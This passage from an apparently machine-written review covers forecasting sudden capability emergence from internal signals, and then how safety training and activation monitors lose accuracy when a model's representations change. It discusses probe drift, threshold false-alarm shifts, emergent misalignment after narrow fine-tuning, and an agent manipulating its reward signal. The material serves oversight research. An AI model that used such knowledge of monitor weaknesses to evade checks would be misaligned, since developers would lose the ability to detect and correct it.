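If a network has to build a mechanism before it can use it, examining the network's internals might help predict a new ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that internal changes and changes in behaviour need not happen together or be equally abrupt. In a language model that Chen and colleagues studied, attention to grammatical structure formed suddenly, but scores on a grammar test improved only later. Singh and colleagues found that a sharp improvement in copying came from the combined contributions of many attention heads that had each slowly become a little better at it. The parts that carry out a procedure can also change while the ability stays the same, so an internal change may not mean that a new ability is coming.

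A progress measure is a number, calculated from a network's internal activity or weights, that changes steadily as a mechanism forms. In the best example, Nanda and colleagues tracked the slow change behind grokking, but only after working out the finished mechanism. According to the review, nearly all evidence for early warnings is retrospective in this way.

### Activity that narrows to fewer directions

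A warning sign would be more useful if it did not require knowing the mechanism. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, propose one for grokking. They take the activity in a network's last hidden layer for many inputs and calculate what share of its variance lies along each of its d principal directions. If the shares are p₁ to p_d, the spectral entropy is

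H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_d ln p_d) / ln d

H is 1 if all directions have equal shares and 0 if one direction has 100%. With four directions, shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give H = 0.68, and shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% give H = 0.42.

In ten training runs on modular arithmetic, H always fell below about 0.61 before the network reached 99% accuracy on unseen data, by an average of 1,020 steps. Accuracy may already have been rising when H crossed that level, because the researchers measured the lead time up to 99%. Keeping H high by mixing the activity for different inputs delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. The delay was about 8,300 steps when they also made the overall size of the weights follow its usual course. This supports a causal role for H, though mixing a network's activity might also slow its learning for other reasons.

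Truong and colleagues also used H to estimate the time remaining, on average 12,370 steps in advance. They report an average error of 4.1%, but their 95% interval extends 6,000 steps in either direction, and the formula explains only about half of the variation.

The signal also failed in simpler networks without attention, where H fell but grokking never followed. The threshold depends on the task too, and was 0.655 when the network had to combine rearrangements of five objects. Researchers would therefore have to watch some networks grok on a new task before they knew what value to look for.

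### A ratio that marks the start of clustering

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, offers another measure that needs no labels. It uses a separate probe that tries to describe a network's activity as several round clusters, without affecting the network. All the cluster centres start at the same point, the average activity. The probe has an adjustable precision β, so each cluster has a variance of 1/β in every direction. If λ is the variance of the activity in its widest direction, the critical precision is β꜀ = 1/λ, and the ratio to watch is

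β/β꜀ = βλ

The probe fits best with its centres together when the ratio of the activity's greatest variance to the variance the probe assumes is below 1. Above 1, the probe fits better if its centres move apart, which suggests that the activity has begun to form groups. For example, if the probe assumes a variance of 2 and the activity's greatest variance is 1, the ratio is 0.5. If training increases the activity's greatest variance to 4, the ratio rises to 2.

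In the theory, this crossing is called a bifurcation because two stable arrangements replace the single one. Visible structure may appear much later, because just past the crossing a small separation grows at a rate proportional to β − β꜀, which is still small. A separation that grows by 0.1% per step needs about 6,900 steps to become 1,000 times larger.

Yang found a delay of this kind in modular arithmetic. The ratio passed 1 within about 40 steps, but accuracy on unseen data did not improve until about step 8,500. Doubling the weight decay cut the delay by a little more than half. Without weight decay, accuracy stayed flat in all three networks. The ratio can therefore pass 1 thousands of steps before accuracy improves, or without any improvement following, so the crossing alone does not predict when a change will happen.

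Yang's largest test used Pythia-160M, but the model's weights stayed fixed while a sparse autoencoder learned to break its activity down into simpler features. After 5% of the autoencoder's training, Yang ranked these features by how consistently each responded to one part of speech. The top tenth ended up with a consistency of 0.82 and the bottom tenth with 0.47, where chance would give 0.22. The early ranking therefore predicted which features would be easy to interpret, but it did not predict what a language model would be able to do.

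A signal can also look predictive because it reflects something simpler, such as a network's depth. In *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, Jithendrakumar (2026) counted sudden internal changes in image networks of three depths. Networks with more of these changes ended up less accurate, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.87 on two standard sets of photographs. But deeper networks had more changes and were also less accurate, and no clear relationship remained among networks of the same depth. On corrupted photographs, the correlation was only −0.19 even before accounting for depth.

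### Forecasts made before the event

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when an ability would appear in each training run and counted the false alarms. In the study, 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings learned an artificial language in which sequences recur. They began to copy repeated sequences well between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the random seed. Forecasting the midpoint, step 6,525, for every run would have been wrong by up to 875 steps.

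Copying needs a previous-token head, so Howe used this head as the warning sign. Howe measured how strongly any head in the first layer attended to the preceding token, and counted a score of 0.10 as a warning. The warning came a median of 975 steps before the ability to copy, and runs with earlier warnings almost always learned to copy earlier. Training error was just as good at ranking the runs by when they learned to copy, but it gave only 50 steps' notice, so in practice it detected the jump as it happened.

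Howe then fixed in advance the rule that the ability should appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction held in all ten runs of a wider network with less repetition in its data, and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. The alarm never went off in networks that could not learn to copy, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer.

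Howe next looked for a case where the rule would fail. In a third language, knowing the previous token was useful even without copying. Previous-token heads formed in all ten networks that could not learn to copy, and the rule gave a false alarm for each. A stricter rule, which also required a slight early improvement in copying, gave no false alarms and a median warning of 1,900 steps.

The interval between the alarm and the ability was not fixed either, since halving the learning rate more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the step where the ability appeared, so after an alarm at step 5,000, the ability would be expected at roughly step 5,930. This proportional rule then predicted when the ability would appear in all five runs at a learning rate Howe had not tried before.

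Label-free signals did worse in Howe's programme. One based on the spectrum of a network's activity had seemed to give warning of grokking 34,200 steps ahead, but in a further test it raised false alarms and turned out mostly to detect changes the experimenter had made to the training. No one has yet tested spectral entropy or Yang's ratio in a comparable way, with a rule fixed beforehand and networks that cannot acquire the ability.

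In the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families of published language models, previous-token heads formed before copying did, which offers some support for the order of events. But Howe had only one run for each configuration, so forecasts for individual runs could not be checked this way. The forecasts of timing come from small networks and concern an ability whose parts researchers had already identified. For most abilities, such as proving a theorem, nobody yet knows which head or feature to watch.

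## What happens to safety training and monitoring when a model's representations change?

Developers train a model to behave well and fit monitors to its internal activity while it represents its inputs in a particular way. If later learning changes those representations, the training may stop having its intended effect and the monitors may become inaccurate. Researchers described a version of this problem for agents with explicitly written goals before modern language models existed.

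### A goal about things the new model lacks

Suppose an agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may refer to something the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The agent's ontology is the set of states or objects in its model, and its goal is a utility function, which gives each state a number. Until the agent has numbers for the new states, it can't compare its options.

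De Blanc proposes translating each new state into a probability distribution over the old states and giving it the average utility of that distribution. A good translation makes the two models agree. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict an action's effect there and translate the result back, we should get the new model's prediction. The same should hold starting from an old state, and both models should predict the same observations. A search program adjusts the translation to reduce any mismatch.

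In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs of the search was roughly this:

| New square | Old square |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
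| 3 | 2 or 3, with equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

Only old square 4 had a utility of 1, so only new square 5 gets a utility of 1, and the agent goes to the right end, as hoped.

The method is less reassuring for other goals. If the agent's goal had been to stand on old square 3, new square 4 would get a utility of 1 and new square 3 about 0.5, so the agent would go to square 4. That is correct if the designer wanted the agent one step from the right end, but wrong if the designer wanted it two steps from the left end. Both descriptions referred to the same square in the old corridor, and neither model includes information about which description the designer meant.

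De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only if the models have a finite number of states and the agent's actions and observations stay the same, and the search becomes impractical for large models. An agent could avoid translation if its goal concerned only its observations, such as a reward signal. De Blanc rejects this because the signal is a proxy for what designers want to happen in the world, and the agent might learn to manipulate it.

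### The sharp left turn

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares called a related worry the "sharp left turn". The worry is that a system's capabilities might quickly extend to many new areas while its alignment, the match between its goals and what people want, does not.

Defenders of the claim often point to human history. People's brains have hardly changed in 100,000 years, yet people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone giving them better training data. They generated ideas, kept the ones that made sense and built on them. Language models, by contrast, have improved mainly because developers trained new ones. A system that learned the way people do would keep changing its concepts and its options, and its earlier safety training might stop working.

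One objection is that good motives generalise too. A model that wants to be helpful can work out what helpfulness requires in a new situation, and developers can describe the behaviour they want in far more detail than evolution could build into human drives. Defenders reply that nobody knows whether a model's motives would survive repeated changes in its concepts. A goal expressed in concepts might carry over better than one tied to a simple sensory signal, but only if the model keeps those concepts, which is the problem de Blanc raised.

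Another objection is that progress will be gradual enough for developers to correct mistakes. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the computing power needed for pretraining grows as the 20th power of the accuracy, so halving the error takes about a million times as much (2²⁰). But this estimate applies to repeating the same kind of training at a larger scale, and is weak evidence about a system that learns for itself. Particular abilities can also jump while the average error falls smoothly. And a transition that takes two years could still go badly if people don't use that time to correct mistakes.

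Public models now do more open-ended learning of this kind than in early 2025, when defenders could say they hardly did any. Agents work out the rules of unfamiliar games and keep files of confirmed and rejected hypotheses. But these files usually concern one task, and the model's weights stay fixed, so this is still a weak test of whether alignment survives extended learning.

Much of the worry about safety training and monitoring doesn't depend on a model forming new representations. A model that has learned never to delete a file without permission could do the same damage, using concepts it already has, if it gets access to a command that overwrites files. Further training on difficult tasks could also re-weight the model's existing tendencies until finishing the job outweighs being cautious. A change of representational frame matters for a narrower reason. A rule, goal or monitor defined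 by the old features may, slowly or suddenly, stop picking out the same things.

### Probes after an update

Researchers can use monitors to measure this effect. A probe that detects harmful requests is a fixed function of a model's internal activity, much as de Blanc's utility function is a fixed function of an agent's old states. If developers update the model but not the probe, the probe is applied to activity it was not fitted to.

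Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, with probes for four properties at six layers. The measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example (such as a harmful prompt) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The updates were quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, and several kinds of fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights:

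| Update | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the original weights | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | 53.8% | 13.75% |

How much a probe's performance dropped depended as much on the property it detected as on the update to the model. Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, partly because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to handle such information differently. The figure was only 8% for probes that distinguish dangerous requests from safe ones that sound dangerous.

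The information had usually survived the update. In a sample of 42 cases, new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions, fitted a map from the new activity to the old, and applied the old probe to the result. This is a form of de Blanc's solution, with the advantage that each prompt shows directly which new state corresponds to which old one. The method repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although a case counted as repaired if the method recovered half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70.

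Other probes have kept working after much larger changes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect unsafe prompts on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each one unchanged to the base model's chat version and to a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set of prompts.

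A large rotation can do little harm to a probe's performance. Suppose safe and unsafe prompts form two equally spread, round clusters whose centres are two standard deviations apart along the probe's direction, which gives an AUC of 0.92. After a rotation of 30°, the separation along the probe's direction falls to 2 × cos 30° ≈ 1.73 standard deviations, and the AUC is still 0.89. The reasoning models' probes did even better than this formula predicts, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

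Duan and Tsatsos disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes safe questions such as how to kill a Python process, and Duan's most durable probes used the same set. But the probes read different positions. Duan used the last token of a prompt in chat format, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of plain text. *Represented but misread* (2026), which studied how models represent the authorship of a text, found that probes reading the text itself transferred between base and final versions with little loss, but transferred less well at the position where the model forms its answer.

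### The same ranking with a different alarm rate

A monitor in use needs a threshold as well as a good ranking. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the AUC stays the same, but more harmless prompts may cross the threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so that 1% of them cause an alarm. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, 15% will cause an alarm.

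*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports almost exactly this. When a probe was moved from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell by less than 0.006. A service with 10,000 harmless prompts a day would go from about 100 false alarms to 1,500. Between two releases of the chat model, the probe made the more dangerous error of missing harmful prompts. The share it detected fell from 74% to 37%, and the AUC again hardly changed.

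Across 18 combinations of model update and dataset, the monitor's false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell to less than half in one. Duan's AUC criteria would have flagged none of them. Shire and Kim propose a quick check that runs stored harmless prompts through the new model and uses the mean and standard deviation of their scores to estimate how many such prompts would now cross the monitor's threshold. In the first phase of the study, this check caught 92% of the cases across layers in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, while an AUC test caught 2%. The check also correctly cleared 90% of the other cases. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts restored the false-alarm rate without new labels, but checking how many harmful prompts the monitor still detects requires labelled examples.

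Safety training itself can make a safety monitor raise more false alarms. After 100 steps of fine-tuning on a safety dataset, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer of Mistral-7B was 10.5 times its target, compared with 1.4 times after the same amount of general instruction training.

### Dictionaries that go out of date

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features from a model's activity, so it describes the model in more detail than a single probe does. That description can change a great deal even when the activity seems almost the same. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples of logical reasoning. At a late layer, the cosine similarity between the activity before and after fine-tuning was 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was 0.56 between the features identified using the original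 dictionary.

These two numbers are compatible. If a model's activity changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1), the cosine similarity is 0.99 because the first component dominates, even though the other two have swapped. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning changed the representation itself, since the dictionary stayed fixed. The size of the change is less certain because the dictionary can exaggerate small shifts. Each feature switches on only above a threshold, so a feature with a threshold of 0.50 is on at 0.51 and off at 0.49.

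How well an old dictionary works after fine-tuning varies widely between models. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which a dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat version. On an early Gemma model, the old dictionary reconstructed the activity poorly. The worst result comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning removed about 80% of the concepts the dictionary had described and made its reconstructions less accurate than a vector of zeros.

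For models that learn from their own output, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proposes training a failed dictionary further on the new model's activity. If the dictionary then works as well as it does for a comparison model trained on real text, it was only out of date. If a gap remains, the representation has changed in a way that adapting the dictionary can't fix. Individual components can also change function. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions that induction heads can turn into heads that identify the task a prompt's examples have in common, so a monitor attached to such a head would then track something else.

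### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that it can begin abruptly. In the small models they trained, a sudden internal change corresponded to a sudden change in behaviour.

Misalignment may begin abruptly even if the model has formed no new representations. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activity for training and test questions in partly the same directions. Both findings suggest that misalignment spreads through representations the model already has. They also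 tried different learning schedules, looking for a run that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned in general, and found no strong example.

This could make early detection easier. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that runs 115 neutral prompts through each saved copy of a model and measures how far the average activity has moved along seven directions that represent character traits. The method estimates misalignment from these shifts, so the prompts don't have to provoke bad behaviour. But the trait directions, like any frozen probe, could stop matching those traits as the model changes.

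Good performance in training cannot rule out such surprises, as Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain with a result from Bayesian statistics. Suppose a simple solution is unsafe, and a safe one has an average error lower by δ but a complexity higher by κ. After n examples,

ln(odds in favour of the simple solution) ≈ κ ln n − δn

With κ = 10 and δ = 0.01, the simple, unsafe solution is more probable until about 9,100 examples, after which the safe one is more probable. If the training data never distinguish the two, δ is zero, and adding more data of the same kind makes the unsafe solution even more probable. The theorem applies to Bayesian learners, and gradient descent may behave differently.

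The formula suggests that the variety of safety training matters more than its amount. But even if varied training made a model behave well in situations very different from those it was trained on, this would not show that the good behaviour would survive a large change in the model's representations. The model might represent all of those situations using concepts it already had.

### Explaining the difference between two versions

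An auditor who examines only the updated model can't tell which of its features are new. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) therefore want developers to explain the difference between versions. Their ten requirements for such an explanation include using the same prompts for both versions, having a control, testing causes by intervening, and separating correlations from causes.

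The researchers tested this on the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The original model recommended urgent care in 29% of 93 emergencies. Fine-tuning on harmful medical advice significantly reduced that rate, by between 9 and 29 percentage points, while a control model fine-tuned on correct advice showed no significant change. The internal activity of the original model and the one trained on harmful advice differed most at the third-to-last layer. When the researchers inserted the original model's activity at that layer, the model trained on harmful advice recommended urgent care 11.8 percentage points more often.

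This shows that the harmful change is present by the third-to-last layer. It may have begun earlier, because the inserted activity also replaces the results of all preceding layers. Inserting activity at the third layer had no significant effect, so the change probably occurs between these two layers.

Comparing the models was especially useful for finding features that had weakened. Of the 20 features that changed most, eight had become weaker, and someone who looked only at the new model's 20 most active features would have missed all eight. One of them responded to injuries, burns and toxic exposures.

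This comparison requires both versions of the model, access to their internals and, for the control, another training run. Ciaperoni and colleagues found that the method needed more computation as they moved from the smallest model to one with 14 billion parameters. Without internal access, an auditor can still compare answers to the same prompts, but can learn less about what caused any differences. The method also starts from a behaviour that someone has chosen to measure, so it would miss changes that nobody thought to look for.

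### Testing a model that keeps learning

Some systems change between releases. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes systems that adapt within a conversation from those that store information for later conversations and those that change their own weights. Two copies of the same model can develop differently because they have different users. A test at release covers only their common starting point, and a monitor calibrated at release may later raise too many alarms or miss new problems.

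The gradual changes can happen without an attacker. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine a medical system that learns from empathetic conversations and becomes worse at reasoning about patients' privacy. They also mention a real case from ordinary training, in which rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model more likely to mention goblins.

Testing every copy after every change would be best, but it isn't feasible when changes are frequent and differ between users. If a million copies each changed once a day and each test cost a dollar, testing would cost a million dollars a day. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two substitutes. Before release, developers would put copies through many simulated histories and record which capabilities and tendencies they develop. After release, monitors would try to forecast how each copy will change.

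Finding rare problems would take many more simulated histories than finding common ones. If one history in 1,000 leads to dangerous behaviour, 300 simulations have a 74% chance of missing it, and it takes about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An attacker can also search for a history that random simulations would almost never include. Forecasting is also difficult because a system's answers influence what its users ask next, so a small early difference between two copies can grow.

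Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to design learning systems that are easier to evaluate. A system that stores its lessons as readable notes would probably be easier to evaluate than one that changes its weights, because a tester could delete a single note and see whether a behaviour goes away.
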